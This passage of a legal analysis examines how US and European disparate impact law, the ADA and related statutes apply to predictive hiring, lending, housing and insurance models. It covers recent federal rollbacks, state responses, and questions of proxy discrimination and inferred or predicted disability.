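To justify the model, the employer would have to validate the managers' ratings as well as the model's scores. It could check the ratings against a measure the managers don't control, such as how many customer problems each worker solves, to see whether workers with the same results get the same ratings regardless of group. It would then have to show that the model's scores predict this independent measure, preferably among new applicants. Such measures can be biased too, for instance if managers give minority workers the most difficult customers.

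In *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court rejected a study that a company had used to defend its employment tests. The study compared test scores with supervisors' rankings, and the Court rejected it partly because the supervisors' standard was so vague that nobody could tell what they were judging. The study also covered experienced workers, most of them white, while the company gave the tests to younger and less experienced applicants, many of whom were not white. Both objections apply to the hiring game, which the employer validated on current staff using managers' opinions. These objections are a stronger basis for a challenge than the model's complexity, because they rely on precedent and do not require the claimant to explain how the model works.

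A model's target can be wrong even when it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Swisher describes a widely used healthcare algorithm that gave Black patients lower risk scores because it treated past spending as a measure of medical need. Spending was lower on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so a model could predict spending accurately and still underestimate how much care Black patients needed. A hospital that wanted to identify the sickest patients could not justify the scores by their accuracy, because they accurately predicted spending, not medical need.

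### Showing an alternative

Even a validated model is unlawful if the claimant identifies a less discriminatory alternative and the employer refuses to adopt it. The law is unclear about how good the alternative must be. In *Wards Cove*, the Supreme Court suggested that it had to be equally effective, taking cost into account. Congress rejected that view in 1991 by restoring the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before the decision. But Pauline Kim notes that courts had not agreed on the standard before then.

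The earlier audit of the hiring game, which traced most of a gap to uneven reaction times, is an example of good evidence. If the employer can remove that input without making the model less accurate, refusing would be hard to defend. If removing it makes the model slightly less accurate, the outcome depends on how much accuracy a court expects the employer to give up. Another alternative is to have the model predict a better target variable, such as problems solved instead of managers' ratings. The employer cannot use a lower pass mark for minority applicants, because Title VII forbids different cut-offs by race or sex.

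Prince and Schwarcz's doubts about alternatives are strongest when the trait itself causes the outcome, because no better variable exists. For the proxies they call indirect, an alternative exists almost by definition. If a model infers sex as a stand-in for height, the employer can measure height instead. But that would satisfy the third step only if it reduced the disparity, and measuring height could easily exclude more women than the proxy did.

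The claimant's main difficulty is that finding a less discriminatory alternative usually means building and testing other models, and the employer has the data. Techniques for this search exist, and an employer can run them for far less money than a rejected applicant could.

### Housing claims after Inclusive Communities

The text of the Fair Housing Act does not set out the three steps. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the act allows disparate impact claims, but limited them. A nonprofit had accused a Texas agency of approving too many tax credits for low-income housing in Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs.

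The Court required "robust causality" between a specific policy and the disparity, to protect defendants from liability for disparities "they did not create". It told judges to examine causation early in a case. Read literally, this requirement would have helped Duke Power, because the company had not created the gap in schooling. A landlord whose tenant-screening model relies on credit history could similarly argue that unequal credit histories predate the model. The claimant's best reply is that applicants were refused because the model relied on those histories.

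The defense is also broader in housing law. A defendant must show that a policy is necessary to achieve a valid interest, but not that it is job related, and the Court accepted that planners may consider subjective factors such as preserving historic architecture. Predicting missed rent would very likely count as a valid interest, so the dispute about accuracy arises here too, but housing law lacks employment law's long tradition of validation studies.

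Some cases about algorithms proceed despite these limits. In *Huskey v. State Farm* (2023), which Swisher cites, a federal court in Illinois refused to dismiss a claim that an insurer's automated tools for processing homeowners' claims produced statistically significant racial disparities.

### Proportionality in European law

European Union law applies a similar test. A neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. British law requires the rule to be a "proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". For the hiring game, finding good staff is plainly a legitimate aim. The model's accuracy helps show that the game is an appropriate means, but not that it is necessary. If a less harmful method would work as well, the game fails the test. The employer must therefore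 consider alternatives as part of its justification, whereas in the United States the claimant must look for them at a later stage.

European courts can also weigh the harm itself. In *CHEZ*, a case about electricity meters in Roma districts, the Court of Justice said that the Bulgarian court still had to decide whether the disadvantages to residents were out of proportion to the company's aims, even if no other measure worked as well. Title VII has no equivalent step, so an accurate model with no good substitute could survive a legal challenge in the United States but fail one in Europe.

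Opacity can count against the employer as well. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish company's pay system was so unclear that women could not tell why they earned less on average than men. The Court of Justice held that the employer had to prove the system did not discriminate. An applicant could make the same argument about an unexplained score, but would first need figures comparing the two groups' scores.

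In December 2020, a court in Bologna applied the test for indirect discrimination to an algorithm that the delivery company Deliveroo used to rank its riders. Riders lost points if they missed a booked session or canceled late, and lower-ranked riders had to choose their hours after everyone else. The algorithm ignored the reason for an absence, so riders who joined a strike also lost points. The court found that this indirectly discriminated against them. Deliveroo already made exceptions for some absences, including those its own platform had caused, so it could have taken other reasons into account.

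In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, whose decisions are not binding, found that Facebook's system for displaying job advertisements discriminated indirectly by sex. The system had learned to show advertisements for stereotypically female jobs mainly to women, and the Institute held that Facebook's owner, Meta, had not justified this. Such a system can predict clicks well, but if women have mostly seen and clicked on advertisements for receptionists, clicks are as poor a target for prediction as the biased managers' ratings.

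## Which laws allow disparate impact claims, and who can enforce them

An applicant can bring a disparate impact claim only under a statute that allows one, and US statutes differ by sector. Some refer to the effects of a practice, while others forbid firms to "discriminate" and leave courts to decide whether that covers unintended effects. Since 2025, federal agencies have largely stopped bringing these claims, leaving them to the people harmed and to the states.

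| Sector | Can effects alone create liability? | Source of the answer | Who is likely to sue now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employment: race, color, religion, sex, national origin | Yes, unless the employer justifies the practice | Title VII, as amended in 1991 | Workers and applicants |
| Employment: age | Yes for employees, disputed for applicants | Supreme Court, 2005 | Workers, and applicants in some courts |
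| Housing and home loans | Yes, within limits | Supreme Court, 2015 | Tenants, borrowers, advocacy groups |
| Other credit | Disputed | No Supreme Court ruling; a 2026 federal rule answers no | Borrowers |
| Federally funded programs: race, color, national origin | Not in private suits | Supreme Court, 2001 | Almost nobody |
| Insurance | Depends on the product and the state | Mostly state law | Homeowners, state regulators |

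The federal withdrawal began on April 23, 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order setting a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted by the federal housing department (HUD, 2026). The order directed agencies to review their regulations and give disparate impact cases low priority. An executive order cannot amend a statute, and an agency cannot overrule the Supreme Court. But agencies can stop investigating and withdraw their own rules, which matters most in sectors where the law depended on those rules.

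### Employment

Disparate impact claims are most secure under Title VII, because Congress wrote the three-step test into the statute. A rejected applicant must first file a charge with the EEOC, but can then sue even if the agency does nothing. If the applicant wins on disparate impact alone, the court can order back pay and a change of practice, but not compensatory or punitive damages. Lawyers therefore have less reason to take these cases, which made the EEOC's own investigations more important.

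The EEOC has stopped investigations based on disparate impact, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democratic appointee on the commission, objected, pointing to biases in AI hiring tools. In October 2026 the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records, according to Colvin (2026), *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. The EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind its 1978 guidelines on selection procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

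Courts can apply *Griggs* without the guidelines, but claimants also need data. On July 21, 2026, the EEOC voted to scrap the EEO-1 report, in which larger employers count their workers by race, sex and type of job. In *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied*, Morrissette (2026) urged readers to oppose the change. The loss would be modest for claimants challenging the hiring game, because the report covers people an employer has hired, not applicants its model rejected.

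The Justice Department went further on June 9, 2026. At the request of the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, its Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, reviewed how the agency interprets Title VII. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) declares the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional and replaces their reading of the statute with a much narrower one:

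- A practice is unlawful only if its effects reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.
- The employer has to show only that the practice rationally serves a valid business purpose.
- Courts should presume that aptitude tests and background checks are job related.

Under this reading, the employer using the hiring game would almost certainly win. The game resembles an aptitude test, predicting good performance is a rational purpose, and there is little reason to suspect intentional discrimination when nobody chose the proxy. But this reading is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, which also concerned aptitude tests, or with the burden of proof that the 1991 text puts on employers.

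The opinion does not bind courts, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out. Private claims remain available unless courts rule otherwise, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional*.

Disparate impact claims are more limited for age. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court allowed them under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, but an employer can defeat one by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Two federal appeals courts have since held that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot bring these claims. A court that followed them would reject such claims from applicants like Derek Mobley, who is suing Workday.

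### Housing

The Fair Housing Act makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race or another listed trait. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court read those words as referring to an action's result, not only its motive. Tenants, borrowers and advocacy groups can sue without going to an agency first.

HUD's regulations had included a test for these claims since 2013. In September 2025, HUD told its staff to concentrate on intentional discrimination, as Calkins and Walz recount in *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. A day later, it withdrew several guidance documents, including 2024 notices on managing AI in tenant screening and digital advertising. In January 2026, it proposed deleting its disparate impact regulations.

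HUD mainly argues that the regulations now have little effect because *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended courts' deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. It would therefore leave disparate impact questions to the courts. But deleting the regulations cannot remove a claim that the Supreme Court has recognized. A renter rejected because of a screening model could still bring a disparate impact claim, but could no longer expect HUD to investigate it. For many renters, a HUD investigation was the only affordable way to find out how the model works.

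### Federally funded programs and insurance

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination based on race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money, which include most hospitals and schools. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that individuals can sue under Title VI only over intentional discrimination. After that, only federal agencies could challenge a practice for its disparate impact alone, by enforcing their own regulations.

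On December 9, 2025, the Justice Department published a rule that removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations. Calkins and Walz expect courts to treat the rule as ending disparate impact liability under Title VI, although other agencies have had their own regulations. The change matters more under Title VI than in housing, because private individuals cannot bring disparate impact claims under Title VI themselves. For example, patients who received too little care because of the healthcare algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs could not sue under Title VI over its effects.

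No general federal rule covers insurance, because Congress leaves most insurance regulation to the states. The Fair Housing Act applies to homeowners' insurance, as in *Huskey v. State Farm*, but not to life or car insurance. The Affordable Care Act applies to health insurers and takes its disability standard from the Rehabilitation Act of 1973. Appeals courts disagree about whether that standard covers unintended effects.

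A 2021 Colorado law directly regulates insurers' algorithms. It forbids insurers from using outside consumer data or predictive models that produce disproportionately negative outcomes for a protected group, but only if those outcomes exceed the "reasonable correlation" with losses and costs. A proxy that predicts claims accurately could therefore be legal, and the insurer in the earlier example that charged more for feature X would have a good defense.

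### The effects test in credit law

The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows disparate impact claims. But from 1977, Regulation B, the federal regulation that implements the act, recognized an "effects test" borrowed from *Griggs*. Under this test, a neutral lending practice could be unlawful because of its effects unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less harmful means.

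The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which has been responsible for Regulation B since 2011, deleted the effects test from it in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The regulation now states that the act does not provide for such a test. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most opposed, and adopted its proposal without substantive changes. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

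The CFPB bases its case on a sentence in *Inclusive Communities*. The Supreme Court wrote that a statute covers disparate impact when its wording concerns the results of an action as well as "the mindset of actors", provided that this reading fits the statute's purpose. The relevant provisions compare as follows:

| Provision | Key words | Disparate impact claims? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Title VII | "otherwise adversely affect his status as an employee" | Yes |
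| Age act, second clause | Nearly the same as Title VII | Yes |
| Age act, first clause | "discriminate against any individual" | No |
| Fair Housing Act, sales and rentals | "otherwise make unavailable or deny" | Yes |
| Fair Housing Act, home loans | "discriminate against any person" | Yes |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | "discriminate against any applicant" | No, according to the CFPB |

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not mention effects, and its wording is similar to the first clause of the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. The justices in *Smith* agreed that this clause does not cover disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau thinks this is enough to show that the credit statute does not allow disparate impact claims.

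Critics have a good answer in the Fair Housing Act's provision on home loans. It has no phrase about effects either, yet the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that it allows disparate impact claims. The CFPB replies that the Court was relying on nearby text, an exemption in the same section that lets appraisers consider factors other than race. That exemption would be pointless if only intentional discrimination were illegal. The credit statute's exemptions, by contrast, permit things that would otherwise be disparate treatment, such as asking about an applicant's marital status. This distinction is fair, but Congress added the appraisers' exemption well after it passed the original provision, so the exemption is weak evidence of what the earlier Congress meant.

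Consumer advocates also point to the act's rule on punitive damages, which requires courts to consider how far a lender's failure to comply was intentional. This seems to imply that some violations are unintentional. The bureau answers that the phrase may distinguish degrees of intent, such as purpose and recklessness. A simpler answer is that a lender can accidentally breach the act's other duties, such as notifying rejected applicants.

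The critics' best historical evidence is a 1976 Senate report, which said that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices" and named *Griggs* as a guide. The bureau does not deny this but argues that a committee report cannot add what the statute's text leaves out.

Lower courts have mostly favored the critics without examining the text closely. In *Miller v. American Express* (1982), the Ninth Circuit ruled for a widow without requiring proof of intent. The company had canceled her card under a general policy when her husband died. By the bureau's count, one other appeals court has accepted disparate impact claims under the act, and two have assumed without deciding that it allows them. After *Loper Bright*, a court that takes up the question will not have to defer to either the old regulation or the new one.

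### What the credit rule leaves of a proxy claim

The bureau kept liability for neutral criteria only when they function as proxies for protected traits and a lender "designed or applied" them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of those traits. For example, a lender that picks ZIP codes to keep out Black borrowers still breaks the law.

Suppose instead that a car lender trains a model on bank transactions, and the model learns a spending pattern that is common among immigrants from one country. The model approves 45 percent of these immigrants and 60 percent of other applicants. An outside expert builds a second model that predicts repayment equally well and narrows the gap to five points. Under the effects test, the lender would probably have had to switch, because the second model meets its business need with less harm. Under the new rule, the applicants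 have no claim unless they can show that the lender wanted the effect, even though nobody designed the proxy and the lender used it to predict repayment.

The word "applied" allows a narrow claim against a lender that discovers the pattern later and keeps using it as a proxy in order to turn immigrants away. Knowing about the pattern and keeping it for accuracy is probably not enough, because *Feeney* distinguishes acting because of an effect from acting in spite of it. Because of the word "advantaging", a lender that drops the pattern in order to approve more immigrants could face a claim from other applicants, although it has a good defense if it simply prefers the fairer of two equally accurate models.

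Some lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could still test for disparities by estimating applicants' race. The bureau declined, calling the subject too detailed for a regulation. It also left courts to decide whether statistics alone can prove disparate treatment. On AI, it argued that disparate impact liability may burden developers and so hold back models that could extend credit to more people. Opponents saw AI as a reason to keep disparate impact liability, because intent is especially hard to prove when a model makes the decision.

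The rule changes less for mortgages than for car loans, credit cards and business credit, because the Fair Housing Act still allows disparate impact claims over home loans. A bank could therefore use the same learned proxy for mortgages and credit cards, and face a disparate impact claim in federal court only over the mortgages.

In August 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the credit act against many non-bank lenders, adopted the same view. Its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* ends the agency's disparate impact cases in every context. It also abandons a 2022 theory that discrimination can count as an "unfair" business practice under the FTC Act, which might have covered sectors without an anti-discrimination statute. The FTC announced that it had approved the statement 2–0 and loosened the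 terms of earlier settlements with car dealers. It will still bring disparate treatment claims over credit.

On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued the CFPB in Massachusetts federal district court over the credit rule (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The plaintiffs also challenge the rule's limits on lending programs for disadvantaged groups and its narrower ban on discouraging people from applying. In 2020 the same court blocked HUD from putting a revised disparate impact rule into effect. Until the Supreme Court decides the question, lenders elsewhere could still argue that the statute itself requires intent, even if the plaintiffs win.

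### State laws and federal attempts to override them

A person who can no longer bring a federal claim may still have one under state law. Greenberg Traurig cites New York and Illinois as states where courts and agencies have read state credit laws to cover disparate impact. On the day the CFPB published its rule, New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may still be unlawful in the state. So the car lender in the example could be liable in New York for using a model that federal regulators accept.

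Several states have made their disparate impact law more explicit while federal agencies have withdrawn from enforcement. New York amended its Human Rights Law in December 2025 to confirm that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects. That month, New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules for employment, housing and lending, which also address automated hiring tools. California's employment rules cover tests of reaction time.

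Illinois law addresses the problem most explicitly. Since January 2026, the state's human rights law has forbidden employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, or to use ZIP codes as a proxy for one. The first ban covers proxies that an AI system learns, even if no one intended them. The second is easy to enforce, but employers can easily avoid it by using other inputs in place of ZIP codes.

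Colorado's AI act, as first passed in 2024, required developers of AI models used in important decisions, and the firms using those models, to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". It defined that term to include unlawful differences in impact. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the act. The legislature later postponed the act's start date from February to June 30, 2026.

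A December 2025 executive order on state AI laws singled out the act before it could take effect, saying that a ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false results. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court. It also told the FTC to explain when a state law that requires changes to a model's truthful output conflicts with the federal ban on deception. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI. The advocacy group Free Press (2026) responded with comments. Its *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* describes the proposal as pressure on AI companies not to remedy algorithmic bias.

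The theory behind these measures depends on a model's original output being true. That is plausible for a repayment forecast checked against real repayments, but much less so for the hiring game, whose model predicts managers' ratings. If those ratings are biased, correcting the model's scores makes the scores more accurate. An executive order or a policy statement also cannot override state law without support from a statute. The FTC acknowledges in its August statement on disparate impact that the statement preempts no state or local law, and HUD wrote the same about its housing proposal.

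### The constitutional dispute

A ruling that disparate impact liability is unconstitutional would do more damage than any of the agency measures, because neither Congress nor the states could restore that liability by statute. The argument for such a ruling comes mainly from Justice Scalia's concurring opinion in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). He wrote that disparate impact law puts "a racial thumb on the scales" because it requires employers to consider the racial results of their policies and change those policies in response. He reasoned that the government may not make private employers discriminate by race if it may not do so itself.

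The FTC adds that firms' only reliable protection from such claims is to balance their results by race. Almost any practice affects groups differently. The law professor Gail Heriot once offered $10,000 to the favorite charity of anyone who could name a job qualification from a real case with no disparate impact on any group, and she has not had to pay. The Office of Legal Counsel would keep the doctrine but narrow it. Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026) quotes a passage in which the office treats disparate impact as a way to "smoke out" hidden intent.

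Defenders answer that a disparity alone has never been enough for liability, because the employer can justify the practice. Charlotte Burrows, a former EEOC chair, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the legal question is whether a screening device measures what the job requires, and that the law protects qualified workers of all backgrounds. An employer can comply by dropping a bad test, without considering any applicant's race. Commenters on the credit rule argued that the CFPB had offered no example of a lender balancing its loans by race. They also noted that *Students for Fair Admissions*, the 2023 ruling the bureau cites, concerned universities that considered each applicant's race directly.

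The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims in *Inclusive Communities* partly because it had limited them to guard against racial quotas. It has not yet ruled on Scalia's argument. Heriot shows how easily a claimant can get past the first step, but not that employers lose at the second, where many practices survive.

For predictive models, much depends on what counts as a racial decision. A developer who compares two models and picks the one with the smaller racial gap in outcomes has considered race, but the chosen model applies the same formula to every applicant. Under Scalia's reasoning, that choice could be discriminatory because the developer acted on a racial outcome. On the defenders' view, the choice is no different from replacing an unnecessary diploma requirement.

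The argument is also weaker for traits other than race. Courts review government classifications by race most strictly and those by sex less strictly, and they uphold classifications by age or disability that have any rational basis. A ruling that ended disparate impact claims over race would therefore give courts little reason to strike down the parallel rules on age and disability. Those rules matter most to the applicants in the hiring game who have the cognitive condition.

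## Disability, health and genetic laws when a condition is inferred or predicted

An applicant who loses points in the hiring game because of the cognitive condition would normally sue under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), which Congress passed in 1990 and broadened in 2008. The act contains several prohibitions, and an employer whose model infers a condition may breach one without breaching the others. The prohibitions differ mainly in whether the applicant must be disabled and whether the employer must know or believe anything about the applicant's health.

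### Who counts as disabled

Minnesota Paid Leave, a state benefits program, reproduces the statutory definition of disability. A person has a disability if they have a physical or mental impairment that substantially limits a major life activity, have a record of such an impairment, or are "regarded as" having an impairment.

Major life activities include concentrating, thinking, and the working of the brain, lungs and other organs. Since 2008, courts have had to read the definition of disability generously. They ignore the benefit of medication, and they count a condition that comes and goes if it is limiting when active, so cancer in remission can qualify. A cognitive condition that noticeably slows someone's responses would probably qualify too, even if treatment controls it at work.

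The wording about a record helps people who have recovered. Someone whose severe depression ended five years ago may still have an eighteen-month gap in their work history, and a model that marks down gaps can penalize them for an illness they no longer have.

Most of the people flagged in the earlier detector example cannot rely on having an impairment or a record of one, because only 14 percent of them had the condition. The definition of disability covers the other 980, who are healthy, only if the employer regarded them as impaired.

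### Whether a score can regard someone as disabled

Congress made the "regarded as" part of the ADA's definition of disability broad. According to the ADA National Network's *What Does It Mean to Be Regarded as Having an Impairment*, the claimant has to show that the employer acted because of an "actual or perceived" impairment, but not that the impairment was limiting or that anyone thought it was. Impairments that are both minor and expected to last six months or less don't count. An employer that turns someone away because it mistakenly believes she has epilepsy is therefore liable unless it has a defense.

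It is less clear who or what must perceive the impairment. If a manager reads a report that labels an applicant "probable cognitive impairment" and rejects him, the manager has perceived an impairment. If software produces the same label and automatically sends the rejection, no person has formed a belief about the applicant. The case for perception is weaker still with the hiring game, because its score doesn't name a condition.

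A claimant could find some support in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), in which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let Derek Mobley's disparate impact claims against the hiring-software company proceed. Workday had objected that Mobley never disclosed his race or age. Judge Rita Lin answered that its tools "could perceive" his race from his degree from a historically Black college and his age from his graduation year. She also refused to distinguish between software and human decision-makers when employers delegate the rejection of applicants, because that distinction would let employers avoid the law by automating. By that reasoning, an employer that uses software to perceive applicants' traits should be responsible for those perceptions.

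But Lin dismissed Mobley's intentional discrimination claims in the same ruling, because Mobley had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday intended the effect. Courts usually treat "regarded as" claims as a type of disparate treatment, so they ask why the employer acted. Proxy capacity shows only that a tool could perceive a trait, and the claimant still has to prove that the perception led to the rejection. A claimant has a reasonable argument if the tool labels people by condition, but a weak one in the case of the hiring game, because the employer can say that it rejected people for playing slowly and unevenly, much as the company in *Hazen Paper* could say that it acted on years of service.

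Applicants who do have the condition could also make an argument from the words "actual or perceived". If the condition slowed their play, they lost points because of an actual impairment, whether or not anyone perceived it. Courts would probably still ask what the employer knew, and these applicants have an easier claim available in any case.

### Tests that screen out disabled people

That claim comes from a rule about selection criteria. ILRU's *Employment*, a page from a disability research center, gives the text. An employer may not use tests or other criteria that "screen out or tend to screen out" a disabled person or a class of disabled people, unless it shows that the criteria are job related and consistent with business necessity. The rule applies even if the employer did not intend to discriminate or know that any applicant was disabled. Because the rule is in the statute, it does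 not depend on the agency regulations that federal officials have been withdrawing.

The words "an individual with a disability" in the screen-out rule make a large difference for rare conditions. Suppose 250 people apply for the customer-support job and five of them have the condition. One of the five (20 percent) passes the game, compared with 122 of the other 245 (50 percent). With so few people in one group, the gap is only about 1.3 standard errors, which chance could easily explain, so an ordinary disparate impact claim would probably fail. Under the screen-out rule, one of the four who failed can sue over the game's effect on her, without statistics about the others.

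She does have to connect her score with her condition. The EEOC's regulation, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Qualification standards, tests, and other selection criteria*, adds the requirement that the test screen people out "on the basis of disability", so her claim fails if she lost the points because of an old laptop. She would probably need a clinician to say that uneven reaction times are a symptom of her condition, and an expert with access to the model to say how many points she lost because of them.

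The employer then has to justify the game, and a general validation study may be poor evidence about a small group. Suppose the vendor tests the game on 2,000 workers, 40 of whom have the condition:

| Group | Workers | Share with high ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast players | 1,600 | 60% |
| Slow players without the condition | 360 | 40% |
| Slow players with the condition | 40 | 60% |

Taken together, 42 percent of slow players have high ratings, 18 points fewer than fast players, a gap of more than six standard errors. But people with the condition are rated as highly as the fast players, so slow play doesn't predict how well they do the job. An employer that has to justify screening out this applicant should need evidence about people like her, although a court might accept the overall study because it looks conclusive, if nobody points out the problem.

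The employer also has to show that a reasonable accommodation would not have enabled her to meet the standard. For the hiring game, an accommodation might be an untimed version or a sample of real work, such as answering five customer emails. Employers generally have to accommodate only limitations they know about, so an applicant is expected to ask. She can see from the clock that speed matters, but she isn't told that the software also measures how much her reaction times vary, so she may not realize that she needs to ask. People who are protected only because an employer regards them as disabled have no right to an accommodation.

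A related rule requires employers to choose and give tests so that the results reflect the skill the test is meant to measure rather than an applicant's impaired sensory, manual or speaking skills. This would help a player with a hand tremor, whose mouse movements might be unsteady for reasons unrelated to customer support, but not a player with a purely cognitive condition.

### When a game is a medical examination

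The ADA also limits when employers may collect medical information. Before offering someone a job, an employer may not give them a medical examination or ask about disabilities, whatever its business reasons. After making a conditional offer, it may examine them if it examines everyone entering the same type of job. Several federal appeals courts have allowed people to sue over forbidden examinations or questions without proving that they are disabled. This rule could therefore protect the 980 healthy people the detector flags as well as the 160 who have the condition.

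The leading case on psychological tests is *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center, Inc.* (2005), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit. Rent-A-Center gave nine tests to employees who wanted promotion. One was the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire that psychologists use to help diagnose mental illness. Three brothers who worked for the company failed the tests and sued. According to Workforce, a trade publication, the trial judge ruled against them because the company scored the MMPI "solely for the purposes of discerning personality traits".

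The appeals court ruled that the MMPI was a medical examination regardless of how the company scored it. According to the trade publication PLANSPONSOR, the judges accepted the EEOC's distinction between tests designed to identify a mental disorder, which are medical, and tests of traits such as honesty, which are not. The MMPI rates people on depression, paranoia and mania, and high scores on some of its scales help psychiatrists make a diagnosis. The court also thought the test probably kept people with mental disorders from being promoted, whether or not the company intended that.

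The brothers' victory was limited. The appeals court upheld the dismissal of their claim over lost promotions, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The trial court ordered the company to remove the test results from its premises and stop using them. Other courts may be less strict. Michigan Technology Law Review describes a split with the Eighth Circuit, which in 1998 accepted a police department's use of the MMPI on applicants.

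The employer using the hiring game would argue that *Karraker* doesn't apply, because the MMPI was built to reveal mental illness and the game was built to find good workers. EEOC guidance from 2000 lists factors that courts use to decide such disputes, including whether a health professional interprets the test, whether it is designed to reveal an impairment, and whether it measures how someone performs a task or how their body responds to it. The law firm Thompson Coe's *Personality Testing* (2006) recommends that employers ask similar questions about their own tests. Most of these factors favor the employer, since no clinician sees the results and the game measures how applicants perform a task, clicking on shapes.

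The game's origin could change the answer. Clinicians assess attention disorders with a very similar exercise, the continuous performance test, in which the patient responds to some shapes or letters and ignores others. The test measures, among other things, how much the patient's reaction times vary. If the vendor adapted its game from such a test, a claimant could argue that the employer, like Rent-A-Center, is giving applicants a diagnostic test and scoring it differently. A vendor that designed a similar game from scratch would have a better defense, even if its game revealed the condition equally well.

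A detector trained to find the condition would be much harder to defend than either version of the game. The EEOC defines a medical examination as a procedure that seeks information about someone's impairments or health, and using the detector fits that definition. Using a model that learns a proxy for the condition while predicting performance ratings doesn't obviously fit it.

### Illness that has not happened yet

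The ADA's protection is weakest when a model predicts illness instead of detecting it. Two federal appeals courts reached this conclusion about predicted illness in 2019, in cases that did not involve AI.

In *EEOC v. STME*, Kimberly Lowe, a massage therapist in Tampa, planned to visit family in Ghana in 2014, during the Ebola epidemic in other parts of West Africa. One of her employer's owners feared that she would catch the disease and bring it back, and fired her when she refused to cancel the trip. The EEOC sued on her behalf, but the Eleventh Circuit held that the owner had not regarded Lowe as having an impairment, because he knew she was healthy and worried only that she might become infected on the trip.

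Ronald Shell had worked at a Chicago railyard for 33 years when BNSF Railway took over the work there and he applied for a job with the company. His body mass index was 47.5, and BNSF did not hire anyone with an index of 40 or more for jobs it considered safety-sensitive. Shell did not have sleep apnea, diabetes or heart disease, but BNSF feared that he would develop one of them and suddenly collapse while operating heavy equipment. In *Shell v. BNSF*, the Seventh Circuit ruled for the railway. It had already held that obesity is not an impairment unless an underlying disorder causes it, so Shell had to base his claim on the diseases BNSF feared. That claim failed because BNSF believed only that he might develop them later.

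Both courts relied on the statute's use of the present tense, which protects someone regarded as "having" an impairment. EEOC guidance had also long said that a predisposition to illness is not itself an impairment. BNSF was therefore not liable for rejecting Shell because it thought he would develop sleep apnea, but it would have been liable, subject to its defenses, if it had mistakenly thought he already had it. This result is odd in practice because the reason for rejecting him and the effect on him would have been nearly the same in either case.

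Present and future impairments are also hard to separate when a model makes predictions. Suppose an employer trains a model to predict which applicants will take long sick leave within three years. Some of the people it flags are already ill but undiagnosed, others will become ill, and the model doesn't distinguish between them. With dementia, the bank records studied by Trendl and colleagues showed differences in spending ten years before customers lost capacity. A claimant could argue that the disease had already begun by then and was a present impairment. Even if that argument succeeded, she would still have to show that the employer perceived an impairment. An employer whose software forecasts absences can say that it was thinking about attendance.

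In *Big Data and the Americans with Disabilities Act* (2017), the legal scholar Sharona Hoffman proposed that Congress close this gap by amending the act to cover people whom an employer perceives as likely to develop an impairment. Shell would have had a claim under that wording. Lowe might have had one too, depending on how likely the owner thought she was to catch Ebola.

Although the amendment could cover nearly everyone, since most people who live long enough develop some impairment, a claimant would still have to prove that the employer rejected her because of the forecast, and the employer could still raise defenses based on safety and the needs of the job. A more serious limit here is that the proposal keeps the word "perceive". It would stop an employer from buying a forecast of applicants' health, but would do much less about a model that predicts performance partly from signs of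 future illness, because nobody at the firm would have perceived any risk. Congress has not adopted the proposal.

### Genetic information

The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 protects people against one kind of prediction. It bars employers and health insurers from discriminating on the basis of genetic information, which in practice usually means information about diseases a person does not yet have. Congress passed it partly so that people could take genetic tests without fearing for their jobs.

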